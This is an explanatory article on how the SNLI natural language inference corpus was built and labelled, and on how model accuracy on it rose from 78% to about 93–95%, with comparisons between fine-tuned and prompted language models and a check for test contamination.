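# Benchmark saturation in natural language inference: the case of SNLI

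## The inference task and how SNLI was built

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 English sentence pairs for this task and serves as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with agreed answers on which researchers compare systems. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) as a hundred times larger than any comparable resource. The best published score on it rose from 78% in 2015 to 93% in 2021, which makes SNLI a compact case of saturation, the state in which scores no longer separate the best systems and are close to the highest score anyone could reach.

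Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. A system reads both sentences and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, or neutral if it may be true. The following are three of the example pairs on the corpus's web page, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
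|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | neutral |
| A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | contradiction |

Soccer is a sport, and readers would ordinarily take males who play it to be men. They could be boys, but all five people who judged the pair chose entailment, and SNLI's labels record ordinary readings of this kind. The pair about the two smiling men is neutral because there may or may not be cats in front of them. The race car pair is a contradiction because the car has a crowd around it, so the road is not lonely. The order of the sentences also matters. If "Some men are playing a sport" is the premise, the soccer game is only neutral, since the sport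 could be tennis.

The usual measure of success is accuracy, the percentage of pairs for which a system's label matches the one counted as correct. Researchers train a system on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on a separate part, the test set. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so random guessing scores about 33%.

### Why entailment serves as a test of meaning

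Researchers proposed testing understanding through inference before the large data sets existed. In the 1990s, the European project FraCaS wrote a set of inference problems by hand and grouped them by the grammar they test, such as quantifiers, plurals and comparatives. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) argued that the ability to draw inferences is "centrally constitutive" of competence with meaning, and concluded that inference problems are the best way to test a language system. In one of their problems, the premise is that no delegate finished the report on time, and the question is whether no delegate finished it. The right answer is "Don't know", because a delegate may have finished late. They wanted such cases alongside the valid inferences because a system that always answered yes would pass a test with only valid ones.

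In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* (2003), Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues made the more modest claim that detecting entailment and contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding text. If one report says that no civilians died in a bombing and another says that two did, anyone who misses the conflict has not understood them. But understanding a text also requires knowing what the world would have to be like for the text to be true, and comparing two texts does not test that directly.

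Their second worry was that inference might be only a symptom of understanding, as spots are of measles. Spots clear up when a patient recovers, but clear skin is a poor measure of recovery if somebody can bleach the spots away. They thought inference was more than a symptom, partly on intuition and partly because standard logic links the ability to derive one statement from another to the ability to relate both to possible states of the world. This reply applies only to systems that reach their labels by inference, and an accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system does so.

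The task also had a practical advantage. A dialogue system may respond well because its designers built in a tightly constrained model of a domain such as ticket booking, which can hide poor language processing. Entailment and contradiction are not tied to a particular application, so a system has less to rely on besides the sentences.

### Small data sets before 2015

A benchmark for this task needs labelled pairs, and for a decade there were few. The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, established the format. The organisers belonged to PASCAL, a European research network, and its *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) describe the method. For the first challenge, annotators gathered pairs, largely from news text, to match seven uses such as question answering and machine translation. They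 labelled a pair true if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text with the help of common background knowledge, and false otherwise. The organisers discarded about a third of the pairs because two judges disagreed or the pair seemed controversial. That left 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test. Systems scored between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The third challenge, two years later, still had only 800 pairs in each part. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes an optional extra task in which systems had to separate hypotheses that the text contradicts from those it neither entails nor contradicts, the same distinction SNLI makes between contradiction and neutral. Only 72 of the 800 test pairs were contradictions, according to *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe,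 Rafferty and Manning, 2008).

A larger set, SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), followed in 2014 with the same three labels that SNLI uses. In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) assumed that understanding a sentence means knowing when it is true. They took descriptions of photos and short videos and rewrote them by rule. For example, they turned a sentence about a sea turtle hunting for fish into versions in which the turtle hunts for food, the turtle is not hunting, or a fish hunts the turtle. Pairing such versions produced about 10,000 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues give the size of the training set as 4,500 pairs, but the task organisers list 4,934 in their own table.

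The rewriting rules made many of SICK's contradictions easy to identify. One competing team picked out 86.4% of them just by checking for negative words. Marelli and colleagues called this approach brittle and wanted future versions of the data to control for it.

The other obstacle was size. Neural networks learn by adjusting very large numbers of weights (internal numerical settings) example by example, so a few hundred or a few thousand pairs give them little to learn from. When Bowman and colleagues tried to adapt a network to the third RTE challenge, which had 800 training examples, no configuration they tried gave a competitive result.

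### Writing the pairs

Bowman and colleagues collected their data on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, from about 2,500 workers. Each task began with an existing photo caption, which became the premise. Nearly all the captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of 30,000 images and 150,000 captions, according to Young, Lai and colleagues in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*. About 4,000 SNLI training pairs came from a pilot study that used captions from another image collection, VisualGenome. Crowd workers wrote the Flickr30k captions. As strangers, they described what was in the picture, whereas photographers tend to write things like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula".

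The SNLI worker saw the caption and never saw the photo. Bowman and colleagues wanted the text alone to settle the label, so they kept the images out of the process entirely. From the caption and general knowledge of the world, the worker wrote three new captions for the unseen photo:

- one that is definitely a true description of it;
- one that might be true;
- one that is definitely false.

The instructions included a worked example about two dogs running through a field. "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of that photo. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false, since the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. These three answers became hypotheses labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively.

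Workers therefore started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. This kept the labels balanced and freed workers from the string-editing of earlier projects, but it also encouraged habits of phrasing that can reveal the label to a reader who never sees the premise. To discourage the crudest shortcut, Bowman and colleagues used a growing list of frequently asked questions to warn workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions. They set no minimum length, and the hypotheses were short, averaging 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the premises.

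*The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016) describes a sample of 100 test pairs that the team tagged by hand. Forty-seven required commonsense knowledge, such as that making a snow angel is a way of playing in snow. In 28, a word in one sentence entailed or excluded a word in the other, as "duck" entails "bird". Only one pair depended on an inserted negation, so the pattern that had made SICK's contradictions easy to identify was rare here. Nine pairs contained grammatical errors or nonstandard grammar, because nobody had edited the corpus. Bowman presents these frequencies as rough because the sample is small.

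Bowman acknowledges that the material has a narrow range. A caption describes one moment in one place and seldom includes a sequence of events or anyone's opinions and beliefs, so inferences about these are missing from SNLI. He presents this as a trade-off for scale, because photo captions let people with no training in linguistics give reliable judgements, and a corpus of this size would not have been feasible without captions.

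### Checking the labels

A hypothesis that its writer meant as neutral may not strike other readers that way. Bowman and colleagues therefore had workers label about 57,000 finished pairs, a tenth of the corpus, in a second round. Each worker saw the pairs in batches of five. Early on, some workers guessed at random, so the team deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers.

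In this round, four people judged each pair, making five votes with the writer's own label. A label with at least three votes became the gold label, which counts as correct. For example, one pair in the corpus has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The writer intended neutral. Two of the four others agreed, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so neutral became the gold label with three votes. This pair counts the same toward accuracy as one with five votes for contradiction.

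All five votes were the same for 58% of the validated pairs. For about 2%, no label received at least three votes. Those pairs are in the published files with a dash in place of the gold label, but Bowman and colleagues left them out of training and testing.

The corpus comes in three fixed parts:

| Part | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 550,152 | the system learns from these |
| Development | 10,000 | researchers check progress and adjust settings |
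| Test | 10,000 | the source of the published score |

No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so no test premise appears in the training data. The second round of labelling covered all 20,000 development and test pairs and some 37,000 training pairs, about 7% of the training set. The other 93% of training pairs have only the label their writer intended. Systems therefore learn mostly from individual writers' labels but are scored against the majority decision of five readers. Excluding the 2% without a label leaves roughly 9,800 test pairs, so one percentage point of accuracy is about a hundred pairs.

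### Two sentences, one photo

The photo caption supplies material and also determines what counts as a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues explain the difficulty with a premise, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean", and a hypothesis, "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The wording does not settle whether both sentences report the same sinking. If they do, they contradict each other, since one boat cannot sink in two oceans. If they may report different sinkings, the right label is neutral.

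Always assuming that two sentences describe the same event gives awkward results, and so does never assuming it. Without the assumption, only sweeping universal claims can produce contradictions, so there are hardly any. With the assumption, unrelated sentences contradict each other. "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event fits both descriptions.

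De Marneffe and colleagues had earlier judged case by case whether two sentences describe the same event. In their view, sentences that place Kennedy's murder in Texas and in Washington contradict each other, because there was only one murder. Two reports of deadly attacks on Iraqi army convoys, with different places and death tolls, probably concern two attacks. This approach matches how people read the news, but it requires annotators to know how often different kinds of events happen, which is a lot to expect of thousands of crowd workers.

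In SNLI both sentences describe one scene from one point of view. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume that any dog in the new caption is the same dog. Likewise, a sentence about a boat in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat in the Atlantic, because both are taken to describe the same boat. A contradiction in SNLI is a pair of sentences that cannot both be true of a single photo, which includes many pairs that are not logical contradictions. For example, a race car can start up in front of a crowd while a man somewhere else drives down a lonely road, but all five annotators correctly followed the rule and labeled that pair a contradiction.

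The sandwich problem partly remains. Bowman notes that some workers wrote a complete non sequitur when they needed a false caption, and that such pairs usually ended up labeled as contradictions. His sample of 100 had two. The reasoning is the same as in the Supreme Court example, but the label is easier to accept here because a photo of one thing is generally not a photo of something unrelated.

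A reader who does not know the one-photo rule, or a system that over-applies it, will get pairs wrong. Bowman and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, which uses the same three labels. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sentence word by word. Its accuracy was 46.7%, whereas answering neutral every time would have scored about 57%. It labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how the two projects had presented the task to annotators. The one-photo rule is an obvious candidate, though they did not isolate the cause.

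### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

When Bowman and colleagues further trained the SNLI-trained network on SICK's own pairs, its accuracy on SICK rose to 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for the same kind of network trained on SICK alone.

Their two-stage procedure became standard in the field, where the stages are called pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model is trained on a large body of data before it is trained on the target task. In fine-tuning, it is trained further on the benchmark's own examples to adjust its weights to that task. This experiment used SNLI for pretraining, whereas most later work on SNLI pretrained models on very large amounts of ordinary text and used SNLI's 550,152 pairs for fine-tuning.

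Large language models can also attempt the task without being fine-tuned on it. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the two sentences and a request for a label, but no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a handful of labeled pairs.

SNLI's labels follow particular conventions, and fine-tuning gives a model half a million examples from which to learn them, including what the workers treated as a contradiction. A prompted model must find the rule that both sentences describe the same photo in the wording of the prompt, work it out from a few solved pairs, or already know it from pretraining.

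## How trained models went from 78% to 93% accuracy

All the record scores on SNLI come from models trained on its 550,000 training pairs. The Stanford NLP Group kept a table of these models on the corpus's web page, with entries from 2015 to 2021. It lists each model's accuracy on the test pairs, usually its accuracy on the training pairs, and its number of parameters (weights). The parameter counts leave out word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words. Scores below come from this table unless another source is given.

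### Two starting points in 2015

Bowman and colleagues published two very different systems along with the corpus, and they scored almost the same.

Their word-feature classifier represents a pair of sentences as a long list of simple features and learns how strongly each one counts for or against each label. Three of its six feature types measure how many words the sentences share, how much their lengths differ, and how far the hypothesis repeats word sequences from the premise. The other three record every word and two-word phrase in the hypothesis, every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech, and similar pairings of two-word phrases. For the soccer pair shown earlier, the pairings include "game" with "sport" and "males" with "men".

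With the shape features alone, the classifier got 50.4% of the test pairs right. With all six feature types it got 78.2%, and leaving out the phrase pairings lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. After 100 training pairs, one of its strongest clues for entailment was "playing" in the premise together with "outside" in the hypothesis, because most of the photo captions in the corpus describe outdoor scenes.

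The second system, the LSTM network from the SICK experiment, has no hand-chosen features and scored 77.6%. It condenses the premise and the hypothesis separately into 100 numbers each, and a small classifying network turns the two lists into a label. Bowman and colleagues kept the sentences apart to test how well a fixed-length list of numbers can represent a sentence's meaning, and they accepted that this ruled out comparing the sentences word by word. Word order contributed little, since a network that added up the word vectors in each sentence reached 75.3%.

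Both systems often missed the relation between ordinary words such as "beach" and "surf" and answered neutral. Every model also wrongly answered entailment for a test pair in which a German shepherd bites a man wearing padded arm protection and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog".

### Lining up the words

When a model condenses each sentence separately, its LSTM must fit the whole premise into 100 numbers before the hypothesis can have any influence, so it uses space on details that turn out not to matter and may lose the ones that do. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) removed this restriction in steps. In the first step, a second LSTM read the hypothesis, starting from the state in which the first one finished the premise, which gave 80.9% accuracy.

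Rocktäschel and colleagues next added attention, which lets the network go back to the vectors it computed for the individual premise words and take a weighted average, giving more weight to the relevant words. Doing this once, at the end of the hypothesis, gave 82.3% accuracy. Doing it again for every hypothesis word gave 83.5%, with about 250,000 parameters, barely more than the original LSTM had. When one sentence mentioned something pink and the other something blue, the weights tended to fall on the clashing colours. They advise caution in interpreting these weights, because the network can also pass information around the attention step.

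Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, went further and dropped the LSTM. They argued that matching up small pieces of the two sentences is often enough. Their model has three steps, which they call attend, compare and aggregate. A shortened version of their own example shows how the steps work:

- Premise: "Because of the thunder and lightning outside, Bob cannot sleep."
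- Hypothesis: "Bob is awake."

In the attend step, the model gives every combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word a relevance score. It passes each word's vector through a small network, then multiplies the two results number by number and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If eᵢⱼ is the score for premise word i and hypothesis word j, the weight is

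exp(eᵢⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the premise words. Suppose that, for the hypothesis word "awake", the scores come out as follows. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Premise word | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 4 | 54.6 | 66% |
| cannot | 3 | 20.1 | 24% |
| each of the other eight words | 0 | 1 | 1% |

The model uses these weights to average the premise's word vectors, so the result consists mostly of "sleep" and "cannot", with very little of "thunder".

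In the compare step, another small network takes the vector for "awake" and this blend, and outputs a list of numbers used as evidence about the label. "Sleep" alone would suggest a contradiction, but the share of "cannot" in the blend can shift the evidence towards entailment. "Bob" aligns with "Bob" and matches it. The model also compares each premise word with a blend of hypothesis words.

The aggregate step adds up the evidence from all the words, and a final network picks the label. If the hypothesis is "It is sunny outside", the word "sunny" aligns with "thunder" and "lightning", which is evidence of contradiction. Alignment also helps with neutral pairs. In the earlier example of two smiling men, nothing in the premise matches the cats in the hypothesis, which suggests that the hypothesis adds new information.

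The word-feature classifier of 2015 also paired up words, but it treated each pairing separately, so what it learned about "males" and "men" did not carry over to "boys" and "kids". An attention model can handle pairings that never occurred in training because words used in similar ways have similar vectors. It also has to weigh only a few relevant pairings per sentence.

Parikh and colleagues' basic model reached 86.3%. They then gave each word's vector information from other words in its sentence, with an adjustment for distance, and reached 86.8% with about 580,000 parameters. The previous best model had reached 86.3% with 3.4 million.

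The basic version of the decomposable model ignores word order completely, and the better version uses very little of it. In one pair where word order matters, horses pull a carriage with people and a dog in it, and the hypothesis is "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog". Two older networks that process words in order correctly answered contradiction, while both versions of the decomposable model answered entailment. All four models failed on a pair in which a woman's eyes are closed in the premise and open in the hypothesis, and on another in which two women at a bar became three. A model with so little access to word order could hold the record partly because most SNLI pairs do not depend on who did what to whom.

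### Putting order and grammar back

The next record came from ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), which Chen and colleagues published in 2016. ESIM keeps the alignment step and adds LSTMs before and after it. The first LSTMs run through each sentence in both directions, so each word's vector reflects its context. After alignment, the model calculates the difference and the product of each word's vector and its blend, which makes a mismatch easier to detect. More LSTMs then process these comparisons in order.

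ESIM scored 88.0% on its own. Chen and colleagues also built a version that follows each sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how its words group into phrases. Averaging the two versions' predictions gave 88.6% with 7.7 million parameters. Grammar may account for little of this 0.6-point gain, because averaging several networks usually raises accuracy whatever their design. Stanford's table lists nine other networks both singly and as ensembles (several trained copies whose predictions are combined), and each ensemble scores 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than the single network.

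Better ways of comparing sentences soon stopped improving accuracy much. By 2018, the best single network that compared words directly across the two sentences had reached 88.9%. Models that encoded each sentence separately, as the 2015 LSTM did, had reached 87.4%, so direct comparison of words added only about 1.5 percentage points by then.

### What pretraining added

All of these networks learned inference almost entirely from SNLI's own pairs. Only their word vectors came from large collections of ordinary text, and those vectors don't represent how words combine. In 2018 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained a whole network to predict the next word in about 7,000 books, then fine-tuned it on SNLI. The network was a transformer, in which many layers of attention connect the words of a text to one another. Each pair went in as one text with a marker between the sentences, so the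 attention layers could align premise and hypothesis without a separate step. This model, later known as GPT, scored 89.9%.

An ensemble without this kind of pretraining reached 90.1% in the same year, so the advantage of pretraining became clear only with the models that followed GPT. BERT, which Google released later in 2018, learns by predicting hidden words in a text from the context on both sides. For MT-DNN (2019), Microsoft trained the large version of BERT on several language tasks at once and then adapted it to SNLI, where it scored 91.6% with 330 million parameters. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) traces the rest of this family. RoBERTa (2019) improved on BERT mainly through larger-scale training. It scored 90.2% on MultiNLI, a corpus in SNLI's format with more varied text, compared with 86.7% for BERT's large version.

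Pretrained models are usually much bigger than earlier networks, but results from ELECTRA-small suggest that size doesn't fully explain their higher accuracy. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters, according to *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025). *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that it reaches 89.3% test accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI. That is higher than any single network without pretrained layers in Stanford's table, including networks with more parameters. Size still helps, and BERT-base, with roughly 110 million parameters, reaches 90.9% in Mashiach's *BERT Base fine tuned on SNLI* (2026).

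Pretraining plausibly supplies the world knowledge that models lacked in 2015. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a race car driver who leaps from a burning car. Inferring the hypothesis, that the driver is escaping danger, requires knowing that burning cars are dangerous. A model could learn this from SNLI only if workers happened to write enough captions about fires, but books and web pages mention it often.

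### EFL and the 93.1% score

The last entry in Stanford's table is EFL, a method developed at Facebook for turning other language tasks into inference (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021, *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*). To classify a film review, EFL treats the review as the premise, adds a hypothesis such as "This indicates positive user sentiment", and predicts whether the review entails it. Detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic work the same way, with different hypotheses. Training on inference therefore helps a model with all these tasks, even when each has few examples of its own.

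An SNLI pair already consists of a premise and a hypothesis, so it needs no recasting. Wang and colleagues say that their method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning for sentence pairs. The EFL model's earlier training sets it apart on SNLI. Wang and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa on the newer MultiNLI corpus, then fine-tuned it on SNLI. Bowman and colleagues had used the same procedure in 2015 to transfer a network from SNLI to SICK.

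The benefit of training on MultiNLI first is clearest when there is little SNLI data. With eight SNLI training pairs per label, 24 in all, EFL reached 81.0%, while RoBERTa without the MultiNLI stage reached 38.4%, not far above guessing. EFL scored higher with those 24 pairs than the 2015 LSTM had with 550,000.

Wang and colleagues' comparison on the full training set exaggerates the gain from the MultiNLI stage. They report 93.1% for EFL and 77.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, but the lower figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports 90.8% for RoBERTa fine-tuned in the usual way, so the MultiNLI stage more likely added about two points than fifteen.

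It is also unclear which pairs the 93.1% was measured on. Wang and colleagues list 9,842 evaluation pairs for SNLI and describe them as the full development set, which does have 9,842 pairs with a gold label. The test set has 9,824, according to both Parikh and colleagues and *Atomic-SNLI* (2026). Stanford nevertheless lists 93.1% as a test score.

The difference between development and test scores is probably small. Mashiach's BERT-base scored 91.0% on the development set and 90.9% on the test set, although some of the models that Rocktäschel and colleagues trained scored about a point lower on the test set. Development scores can also be too high when researchers use them to choose a model's settings, but Wang and colleagues say they fixed their settings in advance. EFL would probably have scored between 92% and 93% on the test set. The highest score in Stanford's table without this problem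 is 92.3%, from a 2020 model that adds a "self-explaining" layer to RoBERTa, meant to show which parts of the text a prediction depends on.

### UnitedSynT5 and synthetic hypotheses

In December 2024, Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues reported a higher score of 94.7% for a model called UnitedSynT5 (*First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train*). They suspected that scores had levelled off because SNLI's training pairs offer too little variety, so they used a language model to write more pairs.

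They set aside 5% of the training pairs as worked examples. For each of the other 521,898 pairs, they gave the premise, a label and two randomly chosen worked examples to FLAN-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, which wrote a new hypothesis to fit the label. For example, given the premise that a boy is eating a banana and the label contradiction, it wrote "A young boy is eating a kiwi." The procedure copies what SNLI's crowd workers did in 2015. The "few-shot" in the paper's title applies most directly to this step, since the final classifier trains on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

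Banerjee and colleagues checked the new pairs with a second model rather than by hand, and kept only those where its label matched the intended one. They also removed hypotheses that already occurred in the training data. These filters took out 54,216 pairs and left 467,683, which nearly double the training set when added to the human-written pairs. The label check keeps labels consistent, but it also removes the pairs that the second model found hardest, so it probably leaves fewer difficult cases in the synthetic data.

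Banerjee and colleagues trained classifiers of two sizes. The smaller one, with 335 million parameters, scored 93.5%, 0.4 points above EFL. The larger one, with 3 billion, scored 94.7%. Three quarters of the improvement over EFL came with the ninefold increase in size. They did not report results for either model trained without the synthetic pairs, so it is hard to tell how much the pairs contributed.

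Banerjee and colleagues say that they follow EFL, but their version differs from that of Wang and colleagues. They write the label into the hypothesis, as in "The hypothesis 'It is raining' is a neutral of the premise", and the classifier judges whether the whole statement is true or false. Elsewhere they describe a classifier with three outputs, one for each label. In one passage every pair yields three statements, one per label, but the printed algorithm inserts only the pair's own label. At test time, a true-or-false classifier has to judge all three statements for each pair, because a single statement with the correct label would contain the answer. The paper does not say which form the test pairs took.

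No higher score seems to have followed. *Don't Learn, Ground*, from November 2025, still gives 94.7% as the best result, as does HyperAI's results page, *Natural Language Inference On Snli*. Stanford has not added UnitedSynT5 to its own table. Pages like HyperAI's, which collect scores from many papers, can contain errors. For example, HyperAI lists Neural Tree Indexers, a 2016 network, at 93.1%, whereas Stanford gives it 87.3%. That row links to the EFL paper, so somebody evidently attached EFL's score to the wrong name.

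### How many errors were left

The table sets out the main steps. The last column is the share of pairs that each model got wrong.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Word-feature classifier | not given | 99.7% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 2015 | LSTM, sentences condensed separately | 220,000 | 84.8% | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| 2015 | LSTM with word-by-word attention | 250,000 | 85.3% | 83.5% | 16.5% |
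| 2016 | Decomposable attention | 580,000 | 90.5% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| 2016 | ESIM with parse trees | 7.7 million | 93.5% | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 2018 | GPT, fine-tuned | 85 million | 96.6% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 2019 | MT-DNN | 330 million | 97.2% | 91.6% | 8.4% |
| 2020 | RoBERTa with self-explaining layer | over 355 million | not given | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 2021 | EFL with RoBERTa | 355 million | not given | 93.1% (development set) | 6.9% |
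| 2024 | UnitedSynT5 | 3 billion | not given | 94.7% | 5.3% |

Accuracy rose by 10.4 points between 2015 and 2016, but by only 4.5 points over the next five years. The slowdown looks milder when measured by the share of errors removed. The models of 2015 and 2016 removed nearly half of the word-feature classifier's errors, and the models of the next five years removed about two fifths of the rest. Over the whole period, the error rate on the test set fell from 21.8% (about 2,140 wrong answers) to 6.9% (about 680). The late gains were still small in absolute terms. SemBERT, another 2019 model, beat MT-DNN by 0.3 points, or about 30 pairs, which may not be a meaningful difference.

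Each gain in accuracy also took a larger increase in parameters. ESIM with parse trees scored less than two points above decomposable attention, with more than ten times as many parameters. EFL added another 4.5 points, with 46 times as many parameters as that version of ESIM.

Bowman and colleagues expected larger networks to do better because their 2015 LSTM scored only 7 points lower on the test pairs than on the training pairs, whereas the word-feature classifier scored more than 21 points lower. The classifier has a separate feature for nearly every combination of words, so it can fit almost every training pair without learning much that carries over to new ones. Accuracy was also still rising as they added training data, which fits the later gains from MultiNLI.

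The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 1.8 points for word-by-word attention to 4.9 for ESIM with parse trees and 6.7 for GPT. Part of it comes from the labels. Most training labels are the writers' own, and the majority overruled the writer on 6.8% of the pairs that went through a second round of labelling. A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore match only about 93% of the training labels. GPT and MT-DNN matched about 97%, so they must have fitted many labels that most readers would reject. Fitting those labels does not raise test accuracy, and a model can score well on the test without doing so. CA-MTL, a 2020 model trained on many tasks at once, got 92.6% on the training pairs and 92.1% on the test pairs, half a point better on the test than MT-DNN.

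## What large language models score when they are only prompted

The claim that large models have "solved" SNLI can refer to fine-tuned models or to models that are only prompted. Models fine-tuned on SNLI's 550,000 training pairs label about 93% of the evaluation pairs correctly. General-purpose models given the task only as a prompt have often scored much lower, and nobody seems to have published a score on the full test set for the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

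### Fine-tuned and prompted models on the same pairs

*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) mainly concerns slang and emoji, but it also reports scores on the original text of the 9,842 labelled pairs in SNLI's development set. Aluguvelly fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and the much smaller ELECTRA-small on SNLI's training pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo received only a short prompt telling them to classify the pair and reply with one of the three label names. The prompt did not define the labels or include any labelled examples. Aluguvelly ran the same comparison on MultiNLI, after fine-tuning on that corpus.

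| Model | How it got the task | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuning | 93.12% | 90.55% |
| ELECTRA-small | fine-tuning | 89.07% | 81.51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | zero-shot prompt | 87.90% | 82.55% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | zero-shot prompt | 66.65% | 65.57% |

On SNLI, GPT-4o-mini got about 1,190 pairs wrong, compared with 680 for RoBERTa-large and 3,280 for GPT-3.5-turbo. ELECTRA-small, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4o-mini by 1.2 points, a small but statistically significant difference. On MultiNLI, where the text is more varied, GPT-4o-mini was one point ahead.

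Aluguvelly's RoBERTa model matched EFL's record of 93.1%, on what appear to be the same pairs, without EFL's extra round of training on MultiNLI. With the full SNLI training set, the MultiNLI stage may therefore have added almost nothing, rather than the two points that a comparison with the 90.8% in *Don't Learn, Ground* suggests.

Aluguvelly tried neither worked examples nor prompts that let a model reason in writing before it answers, and both can change the result.

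### What worked examples add

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. They tested three Llama 3.1 models from Meta, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

The tests covered five datasets: the SNLI development set, MultiNLI, HANS, ANLI and αNLI. HANS and ANLI were designed to defeat models that do well on the older sets. In αNLI, the model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

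For SNLI, the prompt gave the premise, the hypothesis, three options lettered A to C, and the word "Answer". Madaan and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to each letter as the next piece of text, and took the most probable letter as its answer. They did this by comparing negative log-likelihoods, −log p, where p is the probability of the letter, and choosing the lowest. If a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the values are 0.69, 1.20 and 2.30, and its answer is A, entailment. This method means a model cannot lose points for a badly formatted reply, but a model that leans towards a particular letter will keep choosing it.

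Without a worked example, all six models did rather poorly on every dataset except αNLI. A single example raised accuracy sharply. Accuracy improved only slightly after three or four examples and levelled off at around ten. Larger models did better on SNLI and on most of the other datasets.

The smallest Llama reached about 70% on SNLI with five examples. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) repeated the test with two different sets of six examples and got 74% to 76%. It also tested Gemma 2, a Google model of similar size, and found that the two prompted models trailed fine-tuned ones by up to 20 points on SNLI and MultiNLI.

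One example probably helps so much because the prompt contains no instructions. A base model has to guess from the layout that the letter should describe how the two sentences are related, and a solved pair makes that clear. A single pair cannot show where one label ends and another begins, since it illustrates only one label. Its label can also bias the answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* gave five small instruction-tuned models a single example on MultiNLI and two other inference datasets. The example's label made a significant difference for most of the models, and entailment examples worked best.

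A model may get a very low zero-shot score because it misuses the labels, so the score may be a poor measure of how well it can compare two sentences. A model that gave every SNLI pair the same label would do no better than guessing. In an artificial inference task from *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered "true" to nearly everything and hardly ever used the label for "unknown". Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, followed the same prompt reliably.

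### Whether the models had seen the test pairs

SNLI has been on the web since 2015, so a model's pretraining data may include the benchmark's evaluation pairs. This contamination would raise the scores of prompted models, so it cannot explain why they score lower than fine-tuned models. But it could make prompted models look better than they are.

To check for this, Madaan and colleagues needed to know exactly what data a model had been trained on, so they trained two themselves. These had the Llama 3 design, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and were each trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For every evaluation pair, they calculated the share of its tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in the pretraining data. They treated pairs above a threshold as contaminated and compared accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on the remaining clean pairs.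 If contamination had raised the models' accuracy, they would have done worse on the clean pairs.

Madaan and colleagues found virtually no difference in SNLI scores when they left out the pairs that counted as contaminated, even at low thresholds, where those pairs made up a large part of the dataset. They suspect that the matches come from the premises, which are public photo captions. That is plausible, because most of SNLI's hypotheses are too short for an eight-token match to be likely.

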